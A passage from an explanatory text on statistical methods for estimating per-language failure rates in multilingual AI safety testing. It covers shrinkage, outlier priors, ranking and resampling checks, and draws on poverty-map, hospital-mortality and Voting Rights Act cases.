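Ignoring differences between groups altogether makes intervals far too short, as critics of poverty maps argued. A household survey usually reaches too few people to measure poverty in each district, while most censuses reach everyone but do not ask about income. In 2003 Chris Elbers, Jean Lanjouw and Peter Lanjouw published a method that uses a survey to estimate how income relates to other household characteristics, then applies that relationship to census data to predict poverty in each district. *Evaluating alternative approaches to small area estimation of poverty* (Dang, Do and colleagues, 2025, conference draft) reports that researchers have used the method in over 60 countries.

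In 2009 Alessandro Tarozzi and Angus Deaton objected that the relationship between income and household characteristics varies from place to place for reasons the model leaves out. Prediction errors for households in the same district then tend to have the same sign, so they do not cancel out in the district average. Using Mexican census data, Tarozzi and Deaton found that the maps contained useful information but that the intervals were too narrow. Supporters of the method responded with tests on census data from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, where it performed well.

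Both sides may have been right about their own data. Dang and colleagues compared the method with alternatives that also use each district's own survey results, and found the alternatives more accurate in Mexico and about equally accurate in Brazil. The draft attributes this to larger differences between Mexican districts that the predictors did not explain.

The same mistake is easy to make with languages. Suppose a regression on web text predicts the failure rate of an untested language, and the regression line has a standard error of 1 point. An interval based only on that error extends 2 points either side of the prediction. If true rates typically differ from the line by 3 points, the interval should extend 6.2 points either side. The shorter interval contains the true rate less than half the time.

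### Choosing an interval for the decision

Pooled intervals suit decisions about many languages together, such as how to divide a testing budget among 40 languages. A full Bayesian fit is the best default because it accounts for uncertainty in t² and can include shared prompts. If w is below 0.3 for many languages, the tester should also calculate robust intervals and check whether the conclusions change. The report should state that the 95% coverage is an average over languages.

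A claim about one language needs an interval with 95% coverage for that language. In most safety tests, this means a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval computed from that language's items alone. For example, if the highest acceptable failure rate is 10% and a model fails five of 15 items in a language, the Wilson interval rules out release because its lower bound is 15%, but the usual pooled interval does not because its lower bound is 9%.

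The choice also matters when a language has no failures. In the same example, no failures in 15 items give a pooled interval that ends at 15% and a Wilson interval that ends at 20%. The pooled interval ends lower only because of data from other languages, so the difference should not be used as evidence that this language is safe.

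## Finding unsafe languages that pooling hides

Pooling does the most harm when a language has many failures but its pooled estimate still looks ordinary. Suppose results from other languages give a beta prior with a = 2 and b = 38, which has a mean failure rate of 5% and carries as much weight as 40 items. If a system then fails six of ten items in a new language, the pooled estimate is (6 + 2)/(10 + 40), or 16%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 27%. If the true failure rate is 60%, this estimate is too low by a factor of almost four.

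Ten test items could not have prevented this, because even if the model had failed all ten, the pooled estimate would have been only 24%. For a language with a true failure rate of 60%, the average estimate passes 30% at 34 items and doesn't reach 50% until 180.

### A result that the prior makes almost impossible

The same prior gives the probability of every possible result before the test:

P(x failures) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × B(x + a, n − x + b) / B(a, b)

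Here B is the beta function, which any statistical software can calculate. The table uses it for ten items and assumes the languages' results are independent.

| Failures in ten items | Pooled estimate | Chance of at least this many in one language | Chance that at least one of 40 languages has this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2.3% | 61% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.07% | 3% |
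| 6 | 16% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Under this prior, about one language in 10,000 would have six or more failures. It is far more plausible that this language lies outside the population the prior describes than that it is such a rare member of it. The pooling formula cannot take this into account, because it averages the prior and the data however badly they disagree. The Wilson interval from the language's own results runs from 31% to 83% and does not overlap the pooled interval.

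### When item counts carry information

Pooling can also hide a whole group of unsafe languages, even if no single result looks strange. Suppose 20 languages have 500 items each and a failure rate of 2%, while another 20 have 10 items each and a failure rate of 20%. The average failure rate over languages is 11%, but the average over items is only 2.4% because the first group supplies 10,000 of the 10,200 items.

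If a tester shrinks every language's estimate towards 2.4% with a prior worth 40 items, a language with two failures in ten items gets an estimate of 5.9%, while the estimates for well-tested languages barely move. Shrinking towards the unweighted mean of 11% instead gives the language with two failures an estimate of 12.8%, still well below the observed 20%. The underlying error is assuming that a language's failure rate is unrelated to its number of items, which Hull and Kolesár call precision independence.

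Checking languages one at a time would not expose this error. Under the 2.4% prior, about 4% of languages would have two or more failures in ten items, so one or two such results among 40 languages would be unremarkable. The group total is much clearer evidence, because the prior predicts about five failures in the group's 200 items and the test found 40.

### The dispute over hospital death rates

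American health statisticians argued over this problem for more than a decade. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, published death rates for individual hospitals on its Hospital Compare website. About 15% of heart attack patients who reached a hospital alive died within 30 days. Medicare used a hierarchical model that adjusted for each patient's age and medical history, then shrank every hospital's effect towards a national mean. In 2006 the median hospital treated only 15 Medicare heart attack patients, so many ratings depended mostly on that mean.

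Small hospitals, however, tend to have higher death rates. *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010) found, in data on about 3.5 million hospital stays, that hospitals treating more patients had lower death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues analysed 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They concluded that Medicare's model understated the typically poorer performance of low-volume hospitals and recommended adding hospital volume to the model.

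Medicare's administrators asked a committee of statisticians to respond to this and other criticism. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%. The committee also made it a top priority to evaluate separate shrinkage targets for different kinds of hospital. On volume, though, it neither endorsed nor rejected the proposal, for these reasons:

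- Some small hospitals perform well, and a low-volume target would unfairly pull down their ratings.
- Low volume can be a result of poor quality, if patients and doctors avoid a hospital with a bad record.
- The adjustment for patients' condition may work less well at small hospitals, so part of their apparent excess may come from sicker patients.

The committee preferred characteristics such as the number of beds, which recent results do not affect, or volume from earlier years.

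The disagreement was partly about purpose. Medicare had asked how each hospital compared with what a national model would predict for the same patients. But a patient choosing a hospital needs the best available prediction of risk, and using the hospital's size improves that prediction.

George, Ročková, Rosenbaum, Silber and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, then tested the model on new data. They fitted several models to two years of records and kept the next six months for the test. From those six months, they took all 1,302 patients at the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals and matched each to five similar patients at the highest-volume fifth. They then compared actual death rates with each model's predictions for the same patients.

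| | Low-volume hospitals | Matched patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Prediction from Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Prediction with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. Each small hospital had too few patients to show that its rating was wrong, but combining their data provided enough. George and colleagues ask whether the average risk attributed to small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption" and conclude that it was a mistake. Matching cannot remove differences between patients that are missing from the records, so some of the gap may not reflect the quality of care. The model's predictions were still wrong for these patients, whatever the cause.

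The repair changed many of the ratings. Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. The fullest of the new models, which also included staffing and other characteristics, rated 906 of them as worse than average and none as better. George and colleagues acknowledge that a good small hospital may be rated poorly because others its size have poor results. The debate was still going on when *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) again argued for including volume and cited the committee in support.

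The committee's objections apply to languages too. The system works well in some languages with few items. A tester who adds items wherever failures appear makes the item count depend on the results. Translations and judges may also be worse in languages with few items, which can create a difference that the system did not cause. Resource level is therefore a better covariate than item count, much as a hospital's number of beds is a safer choice than its volume. Bohl (2013) advises justifying any grouping both conceptually and empirically.

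### Ranking languages and counting the unsafe ones

Pooled estimates are wrong for some purposes even when the prior is correct. Take the earlier example of 15 items per language, with normally distributed true rates (mean 10%, standard deviation 5 points) and w of about 0.3. Among 100 such languages, 16 on average have a true rate above a 15% limit. About 29 direct estimates exceed that limit, because chance spreads them too widely, but only about three pooled estimates do. A developer who counts pooled estimates above the limit would miss most of the languages whose true rates exceed it.

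The pooled estimates are less spread out than the true rates, with variance w × t² instead of t². In 1984 Thomas Louis proposed stretching them until the variances match. In this simple case, that means dividing each estimate's distance from the mean by √w, which raises the weight on the direct estimate from w to √w, here from 0.3 to 0.55. The expected number of languages with estimates above 15% is then correct. The typical error rises from 4.2 points to about 4.8, compared with 7.6 for direct estimates.

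Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, sought one set of estimates that would serve for the individual values, their ranking and their overall distribution. No set can be best at all three, but they found that theirs did well on each. The method has three steps:

1. Average the fitted distributions of all the languages' failure rates into one distribution.
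2. Take as many evenly spaced percentiles from it as there are languages.
3. Rank the languages and give the highest value to the language with the highest rank, the next value to the next language, and so on.

According to *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, assuming the wrong shape for the distribution harms these estimates more than ordinary pooled estimates, because they use the whole shape. They also raise the estimate for an extreme language very little. If 39 other languages behave as the 5% prior predicts, the estimate for the language with six failures in ten rises only from 16% to about 18%.

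Sorting the estimates also gives a poor ranking when languages have different numbers of items. Laird and Louis, in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, point out that the best ranks generally differ from the order of the estimates. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, explain how the common shortcuts fail. Languages with few items tend to land at both ends of the list when direct estimates are sorted, and languages with many items tend to land there when the sorting is by statistical significance.

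For a general ranking, one recommended method is to add up the probabilities that a language's failure rate is at least as high as each other language's, then sort by the total. To find the languages above a limit, the tester should sort by the probability of exceeding it. Either order can differ from the order of the pooled estimates. Under the 5% prior, a language with 38 failures in 200 items has a pooled estimate of 16.7%, and one with six failures in ten items has a pooled estimate of 16%. But the probability that the true rate is above 20% is about 9% for the first language and 21% for the second. Adding up every language's probability of exceeding the limit gives the expected number of languages above it.

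Ash and colleagues recommended publishing such probabilities for hospitals. They expected this to reduce disagreement over shrinkage, because the choice of prior usually affects the probabilities less than the estimates. That does not hold for a language with an extreme result. For the language with six failures in ten items, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 20% is 21% with the 5% prior and 99.8% with a uniform prior.

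Identifying the single worst language is even harder. Lin and colleagues found that even the best possible ranks can perform poorly in realistic settings, and they recommend always reporting how well the ranking is likely to have performed. For languages, the most useful figure to report is the probability that the language ranked worst really is the worst.

### Priors that allow for outliers

A beta or normal prior treats extreme languages as practically impossible. A tester can instead use a mixture that gives each language, for example, a 95% chance of coming from the 5% prior and a 5% chance of being an outlier with a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. The test results then shift weight toward the explanation that fits them better. The table compares two such mixtures with the ordinary prior. The last column applies a limit on shrinkage, which the next part explains.

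| Failures in ten items | Ordinary prior | 1% chance of an outlier | 5% chance of an outlier | Limited shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 12% | 18% | 29% | 30% |
| 5 | 14% | 35% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 | 16% | 55% | 58% | 49% |

The mixture solves the original problem. It barely changes the estimates for ordinary languages, but for a language with six failures, allowing even a 1% chance that it is an outlier raises the estimate to 55%.

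A mixture works much less well for a moderately unsafe language. If the true rate is 30%, the most likely result is three failures in ten items, which gives an estimate of 11% or 15%. Ash and colleagues expected mixtures to make little difference for hospitals with few deaths, because such results fit both explanations about equally well. The same is true of two failures in ten, which are only 1.2 times as likely under the outlier explanation as under the ordinary prior. Six failures are about 1,050 times as likely, so ten items can be enough to detect an outlier if failures are otherwise rare.

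Between these cases, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance that a language is an outlier, which the tester has to choose because 40 languages provide little evidence of how common outliers are. With four failures, raising that chance from 1% to 5% raises the estimate from 18% to 29%. The 29% is an average of two possibilities, about 12% if the language is ordinary and 42% if it is an outlier, and a report should give both.

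A heavy-tailed prior, such as a t distribution with few degrees of freedom, has a similar effect without a separate outlier group. Ash and colleagues show that a t prior with five degrees of freedom gives nearly the same estimates as a normal prior when the direct estimate is within two standard errors of the mean. Beyond that range, it shrinks estimates less than the normal prior does. In their example, very extreme estimates move toward the mean by a roughly fixed amount rather than a fixed proportion.

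A heavy-tailed prior can still hide an unusual group. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) applied a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls small differences strongly towards zero and changes large ones little, to a trial of a lymphoma drug in 1,202 patients. Overall, the rate of disease progression or death on the new drug was 0.66 times the rate on the old one. In low-risk patients the ratio was 1.17, which suggested no benefit but was based on only 40 events. The horseshoe prior moved this estimate to 0.74, about four-fifths of the way to the overall result on a logarithmic scale.

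Nobody knows whether that correction was right. The interval still ran from 0.52 to 1.54, so it did not exclude harm. In simulations, the method greatly reduced the overall error but gave biased estimates for subgroups that really differed.

### Limits on shrinkage

A simpler repair is to limit how far pooling can move any estimate. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested this on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of it. Ordinary shrinkage cut the total squared error by 71%, but it did badly for Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was known to be exceptional. Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 attempts and .346 afterwards, but the shrunken estimate was .290.

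Efron and Morris then allowed no estimate to move more than 0.68 standard errors, which gave .351 for Clemente. In theory, this limit cuts the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.6 to 1.5 times that of the direct estimate, and keeps 80% of the total gain from shrinkage.

The limit also keeps estimates close to results that were low only because of bad luck. Thurman Munson started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Ordinary shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the limited version raised it only to .218. The largest error among the 18 players was therefore bigger with the limit than without it, and the total error rose slightly.

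For safety tests, the limit can be applied to decreases in the estimated failure rate but not to increases. Limiting increases would stop pooling from raising the estimate for a language with no failures, even though so few items give little evidence that it is safe. The last column of the earlier table uses the baseball limit in this one-sided form, on a transformed scale that keeps the standard error roughly constant. It does better than the mixtures for three failures in ten. But under the 5% prior, about one language in 40 will have three or more failures mostly by chance, and its estimate will be 21% or higher. The one-sided rule also biases the average upwards, so these estimates are unsuitable for calculating an overall failure rate.

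### Covariates and conflict checks

Covariates are the best protection against a shift in a whole group, as the hospital data showed, but they can hide an exception within the group. Suppose the tester in the earlier example shrinks the estimates for the 20 poorly tested languages towards that group's mean of 20%, again with a prior worth 40 items. A language in the group with a true rate of 2% will probably have no failures, and its estimate will then be 16%. A language with a true rate of 60% will get an estimate of 28% on average.

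A conflict check shows the tester that the prior and the data disagree, but doesn't change any estimates. For single languages, the tester calculates the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one, as in the first table. If the tester investigated every language with five or more failures in ten, a test of 40 languages would have only a 3% chance of a false alarm. This rule would find a language with a true rate of 60% about 83% of the time, but one with a true rate of 30% only 15% of the time. Lowering the threshold to four failures raises these detection rates to 95% and 35%, but also raises the chance of a false alarm to 16%.

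The tester should estimate the prior without the language under examination, because an outlier widens the prior and so looks less unusual. If the method of moments includes the language with six failures, the estimated standard deviation between languages rises from 3.4 points to about 9. The chance of such a result then appears to be one in 130, which is not alarming among 40 languages, rather than one in 10,000. The wider prior does raise the language's own estimate to about 40%. However, this prior has the weight of only about six items instead of 40, so the other 39 languages lose most of the benefit of pooling.

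The tester needs to apply George and colleagues' hospital check to groups of languages, such as all those with fewer than 20 items or all those with little web text. The tester adds up the predicted failures in each group and compares the total with the actual number, preferably on items left out of the fit. This can detect a moderate shift across a group that would not be visible in any single language, but a lone unsafe language has little effect on the group total. The tester therefore needs to check individual languages as well, and should choose the groups before seeing the results, because some grouping will always look odd by chance.

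### Whether other communities' data should count

With ten test items and a prior worth 40 items, four-fifths of the weight in a language's estimate comes from other languages. With 500 test items, the share is about 7%. Speakers of the least-tested languages therefore get safety estimates based mainly on other languages' data, although they rarely had any say in how many items their own language received.

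The argument for pooling is that relying on ten items alone also treats people badly, because a developer might withdraw a useful service or release a harmful one. If the prior is sound, pooling makes the estimates behind such decisions more accurate on average. Insurers have long pooled accident rates across categories of driver for this reason, as Ash and colleagues note. The US government also uses pooling to estimate local poverty, and it uses those estimates to help distribute billions of dollars in school aid, with little controversy.

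The same committee describes a case in which pooling met strong resistance. In the 1980s Eugene Ericksen and Joseph Kadane proposed correcting the US census with a regression that smoothed local estimates. David Freedman and William Navidi objected that it was wrong to smooth data across state boundaries when the results could move seats in Congress between states. If a state loses a seat because of data from other states, telling it that the estimates are more accurate on average does little to address its complaint.

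Estimation errors can harm a language's speakers while benefiting someone else. If pooling turns a 60% failure rate into an estimate of 16%, the developer can publish a better result while speakers face the harm. Pooling toward a low-resource target can also turn a 2% rate into an estimate of 16%, and speakers may then lose access to a system that works well for them.

Other languages could affect the standard for judging a language as well as the estimate of its failure rate. Ash and colleagues allowed a hospital's characteristics to influence the estimate of its performance, but not the benchmark for judging it. In a talk listed by the American Public Health Association (APHA), however, a member of Ash's committee argued that expectations reflecting hospital size would give good hospitals, small and large, a better chance of recognition. For languages, the committee's rule is safer because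 a 20% failure rate exposes Yoruba speakers to the same risk whether or not other low-resource languages have similar rates. Comparing Yoruba only with those languages would make a shared weakness look acceptable.

Data from other languages can reasonably raise concern about a language, for example by moving it up the list for investigation when its own ten items show no failures. Using those data to dismiss failures that did occur is much harder to justify. Six failures in ten items should count as evidence that a language is unsafe until a speaker has checked the translations and labels, or further items in that language show otherwise.

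## Testing the estimates, reporting them and deciding where to add items

Pooled estimates depend on assumptions that are impossible to check with only a few items. To check them, a tester can take languages with many items, hide most of the results, estimate each language's failure rate from the rest and compare the estimates with the rates from the full results. Fogliato et al. and Kawano et al. tested accuracy estimates this way, and the same approach works for safety.

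### The resampling test

1. Choose a published test with several hundred items in each language, and treat the failure rate on all of a language's items as its true rate.
2. Draw ten prompts at random and take the results for those same prompts in every language. Do the same with 25 and 50 prompts.
3. Use only the drawn items to calculate direct estimates, pooled estimates and their intervals. This includes estimating the mean, any regression and the between-language variance again.
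4. Record the error of each estimate, whether each interval contains the true rate, and which languages above a chosen safety limit have estimates below it.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and report the results for each language as well as the averages.

The draws should allow the same prompt to come up twice. Otherwise a sample of 50 from a list of 200 contains a quarter of the prompts used to calculate the "true" rate, and the variance of its estimate comes out about 25% too low.

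Akinode and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 343 locally written prompts in eight languages, so their results can serve as an example. The failure rates had a mean of 28.8% and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, which corresponds to a beta prior equivalent to 31 items. If the tester keeps that prior fixed, the average results over endless draws can be calculated from the binomial distribution without random simulation. The table gives these results for a safety limit of 35%, which is high because the prompts are hard. Akinode and colleagues did not run this test against a safety limit themselves.

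| | 10 items | 25 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error over eight languages, direct | 14.1 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Typical error over eight languages, pooled | 7.0 points | 6.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Coverage for Yoruba, Wilson interval | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Coverage for Yoruba, pooled interval | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Yoruba (true rate 40.2%) missed, direct | 38% | 27% | 23% |
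| Yoruba (true rate 40.2%) missed, pooled | 83% | 58% | 44% |
| Swahili (true rate 27.7%) wrongly flagged, direct | 29% | 24% | 13% |
| Swahili (true rate 27.7%) wrongly flagged, pooled | 3% | 6% | 4% |

With ten items, pooling halves the typical error, and its interval for Yoruba has the intended coverage. A tester who checked only those two measures would approve a method that fails to flag Yoruba as above the 35% limit in 83% of draws. The pooled estimate exceeds 35% only when there are at least six failures in ten, and a language with Yoruba's true rate produces four on average. Flagging every language whose pooled interval extends above 35% would not help, because even a language with no failures in ten has an interval that reaches the limit.

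Pooling would do worse in a full run of the test, because the tester would also have to estimate the prior from each small sample. With ten items per language, the estimated between-language variance would be zero in roughly a third of draws, and in those draws all eight languages, including Yoruba, would get the same estimate.

Eight languages are few for such a test. *How I Aligned Your Model* covers 60, with 200 harmful requests and up to 15 variants of each request per language. A tester using that material should sample whole requests, with all their variants, rather than individual variants. The AI system also needs to fail often enough for the test to separate good methods from bad ones. Qwen3.5-27B failed on only 0.4% of the translated prompts, so even 50 items in a language would include no failures about 82% of the time. Olmo-3.1-32B failed on 13.7% of them, so it would be a better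 choice.

### Why good results may not carry over to scarce languages

The languages with enough items for a resampling test are usually those with the most text. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues has about 20,000 test items and 13 language settings, including Dutch, Korean and two kinds of French, but it covers no language with little web text.

True failure rates may vary much less among high-resource languages than among low-resource ones. In the refusal data from Aziz and colleagues, the standard deviation for one model was 3 points among high-resource languages and 14 among low-resource ones. If rates average 10%, a standard deviation of 3 points corresponds to a prior worth 99 items, while one of 14 points corresponds to at most 12 items, whatever the average. A method could therefore pass the test on high-resource languages with a prior about eight times too strong for the languages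 that need pooling.

The test also depends on the labels being correct. If a judge misses half the failures in a language, it misses them in both the small draws and the full data, so the estimates can match a "true" rate that is far too low. Human checks are too limited to rule this out. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, speakers of 11 of the 60 languages rated samples of the prompts, with only one or two raters per language. Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five AI models agreed on its label. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the doubtful cases that someone testing a new language will meet.

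The most direct remedy is to collect a few hundred items in two or three scarce languages and run the test on those. At the prices Akinode and colleagues paid, 300 prompts with one labelled response each would cost about $210 per language, if the tester can find speakers.

### Leaving out a language, or some of its items

A tester can also leave out one language at a time, predict its failure rate from the others and compare the prediction with its direct estimate. The direct estimate contains chance error, so the tester should subtract its sampling variance from the squared difference. This test measures how well the covariates predict the failure rate of a language with no items. Enevoldsen and colleagues used it this way for accuracy on maths problems.

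Leaving out one language at a time is a poor way to decide how far to shrink the estimate for a language that does have items. Suppose one method gives all eight languages in the example the same estimate and another pools them partially. With 50 items per language, the first method's typical error is 8 points and the second's is 5. But when a language has no items, both methods predict roughly the average of the other seven, so this test barely distinguishes them.

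Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, show that this test can even lead to the wrong choice of method. They simulated 50 surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces and compared a standard model with one whose prior almost ruled out differences between provinces. Leaving out one province at a time favoured the second, over-smoothed model in all 50 surveys, although its estimates were less accurate. Such a model barely uses a province's own data, so leaving them out does little to worsen its predictions.

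Their alternative leaves out some of the data from every province. They split the households in each sampled neighbourhood into five groups, fit the models to four groups and compare the results with direct estimates from the fifth, taking each group in turn. For languages, the tester would split the prompts, keeping all translations of a prompt in the same group. The score for a language is

score = average squared difference − v + 2c

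where v is the variance of the held-out direct estimates and c is their covariance with the model's estimates. Subtracting v removes the noise in the held-out results. The covariance is needed because a chance failure that lands in the held-out group is missing from the other four, so the two estimates tend to move in opposite directions.

One bias remains. If the whole sample happens to contain too many failures, every group tends to contain too many, and a model that follows the data closely looks better than it is. Dong and Li therefore call a comparison inconclusive unless the difference between two scores exceeds

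2 × √(2 × variance of direct estimate × sum of the two models' variances)

In their simulations, the over-smoothed model scored worse by more than this threshold every time, while the comparison of two reasonable models was inconclusive. On real data from Zambia's 2024 survey, the overall comparison of the two reasonable models was again inconclusive, but the scores for single provinces showed that one of them shrank the estimates for Lusaka and Copperbelt, the provinces with the highest literacy, too far.

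The threshold makes the method nearly useless for very small tests. In the eight-language example with ten items each, partial and complete pooling differ in expected squared error by about 16 squared points, but the threshold is about 280. The difference reaches the threshold only at around 100 items per language. The simulated surveys had 1,500 households per province, and Dong and Li leave more extreme data shortages as an open question.

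### Where to add items

A tester with money for more items could add them in the language with the widest interval, the one whose estimate is closest to the safety limit, or the one whose direct and pooled estimates differ most. The following invented example uses a safety limit of 15% and a prior with a mean of 10% and the weight of 20 items.

| Language | Items (failures) | Direct estimate, Wilson 95% interval | Pooled estimate | Weight on own items |
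|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (5) | 12.5% (5.5% to 26.1%) | 11.7% | 0.67 |
| B | 5 (1) | 20.0% (3.6% to 62.4%) | 12.0% | 0.20 |
| C | 10 (4) | 40.0% (16.8% to 68.7%) | 20.0% | 0.33 |
| D | 200 (40) | 20.0% (15.0% to 26.1%) | 19.1% | 0.91 |

Suppose the tester can add 60 items. Language B has the widest interval, A has the direct estimate closest to the limit, and C has the largest disagreement.

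Language A is a bad choice for extra items, even though it is close to the limit. If its true rate is 12.5%, distinguishing that from 15% would take nearly 800 items, and adding 60 would leave an interval of about 7% to 20%. A mistake about Language A would also matter less, because its true rate is probably not far above the limit. Being close to the limit is a reason to add items to a language only when the available items could be enough to tell which side of the limit its rate is on.

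The tester should add 20 items for language C first. These should produce about eight failures if the direct estimate is right and about four if the pooled estimate is right. The tester should look at the 20 results separately before combining them with the first ten, because C was singled out for its four failures, which may be partly bad luck. The new results won't have that selection bias. A speaker of C should also check the four failures and their translations, which may explain the disagreement between the estimates with less work than adding items.

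The other 40 items should go to B. If B's true rate is near 12%, its interval would shrink to roughly 6% to 26%. A tester with many languages should first bring each one up to a minimum number of items, because the first additions help most. For a language with no failures, the upper limit of the Wilson interval falls from 28% with 10 items to 11% with 30 and 7% with 50.

The release decision could still change the order in which languages get more items. If the developer plans to release the system only in A, more items in B and C would add little for that release, and the tester should find out whether the budget covers 800 items in A.

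### What to publish and what to withhold

A reader needs at least the columns of that table to check a pooled estimate. The item count and the weight show that B's 12% comes mostly from other languages. The pooled estimates also need intervals and a statement of whether the coverage holds for each language or only on average.

Below the table, the tester should describe the population of prompts and the prior, list the covariates with their estimated effects, and say which languages the prediction was based on. The tester should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each language, with the number of human labels used to estimate them. Any missing figure should be marked as missing, because filling in an average from other languages would suggest that someone had checked the judge in that language. The notes should also include the results of the resampling test, including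 how often the method missed an unsafe language.

Statistical agencies withhold estimates that are too uncertain, and many of their rules use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. Slud, Franco and colleagues (2022) describe the rules for the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau household survey, in *Statistical Methodology (2021) for Voting Rights Act, Section 203 Determinations*. In each published table, most of the key estimates must have a coefficient of 0.30 or less, and the Bureau regards any single estimate with a coefficient above 0.61 as unreliable.

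This rule suits population counts better than rare failures. When failures are rare, the coefficient is roughly one divided by the square root of their number, so a direct estimate needs about 11 failures to meet the first limit and three to meet the second. A language with two failures in 200 items has a coefficient of 0.70, so its rate would be withheld even though its Wilson interval is only 0.3% to 3.6%. Language C has a coefficient of 0.39, so its rate would count as usable even though its interval is 17% to 69%. A limit on the interval's width in percentage points is a better way to decide whether to publish a failure rate.

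Such a rule has a different problem with pooled estimates, which can appear precise even with almost no local data. Slud and colleagues estimated illiteracy rates among citizens with limited English, by place and language group. Where the survey reached just one voting-age member of a group in a place, 41.7% of the pooled estimates had a coefficient below 0.6, compared with 0.3% of the direct estimates. The weight a pooled estimate gives to the language's own items is a better criterion for withholding it.

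A tester could, for example, label any pooled estimate with a weight below 0.3 as a prediction from other languages, and withhold it if the language fails a conflict check. The threshold is a judgement, and the tester should set it before seeing the results. The tester should always report the counts, because a developer who withheld the result for C would hide four unsafe responses in ten, whereas an agency that withholds an unreliable income estimate does little harm.

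### How the US decides who gets ballots in their language

Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act is a rare case in which pooled estimates for language groups directly determine what a government must do. It requires some places to provide ballots and other voting materials in Spanish or in Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native languages. For a county or town, a language group qualifies if its members with limited English make up more than 5% of all voting-age citizens or number more than 10,000. Their illiteracy rate must also exceed the national rate, which was 1.31% in the 2021 round. The law defines illiteracy as less than a fifth-grade education.

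The Census Bureau has to apply these rules every five years to 73 language groups in nearly 8,000 places. In about 495,000 of the 574,000 combinations of group and place, the survey included no voting-age member of the group, and in another 21,000 it included only one. The Bureau has therefore used small area models since 2011.

Slud and colleagues fitted a separate model for each language group to estimate the share of citizens among its voting-age members, the share of those citizens with limited English, and the illiteracy rate among them. Each place's estimate combines local survey results with a prediction based on data for the same group elsewhere and on covariates such as education and the share of foreign-born residents. Data on Vietnamese speakers in one county can therefore affect the estimate for Vietnamese speakers in another, but data on Korean speakers do not. The nearest equivalent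 for AI safety would be to borrow from tests of other systems in the same language, but the refusal data gave little support for doing so in low-resource languages.

The covariates were weak predictors. Across language groups, the correlation between predictions from covariates alone and the direct estimates of limited English ranged from almost zero to 0.26. Even so, pooling considerably reduced the reported uncertainty. Where the survey had reached 21 to 50 people in a group, pooling raised the share of limited-English estimates with a coefficient below 0.6 from 30% to 70%.

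The model mostly led to the same decisions as direct estimates would have, but some places gained coverage and others lost it. The choice of method mattered most near the 5% limit. For 140 combinations that met the illiteracy condition and fell short of 10,000 people, the direct estimate's 90% interval included 5%, and 59 of them qualified. The law requires comparing a single estimate with the limit, however uncertain that estimate is, and a group that falls just below has to wait for the next round. A developer can instead collect more items before deciding, or require evidence that the rate is below the limit before releasing a system.

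Slud and colleagues judge the pooled estimates more accurate because their estimated errors are smaller. They also found that totals over larger groups of places agreed reasonably well with the direct estimates. Neither check shows whether the model was right about a particular town, because no one knew the true figures. The model also assumes that the estimated size of a group in a place is unrelated to the estimated shares. This held approximately for 11 of the 12 groups they examined but failed for a catch-all category of American Indian and Alaska Native people from many unspecified tribes. A tester who treats all low-resource languages as one group could have a similar problem.

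The procedure's main strength is that outsiders can examine it. The law fixes the limits in advance, and the Bureau publishes its method and a file of the underlying estimates. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, a modelling error in the 2021 round left blank some values that the model should have predicted for two groups, Houma and unspecified Alaska Native tribes. The Bureau disclosed the error alongside the data and found that the missing values would not have changed any decision.
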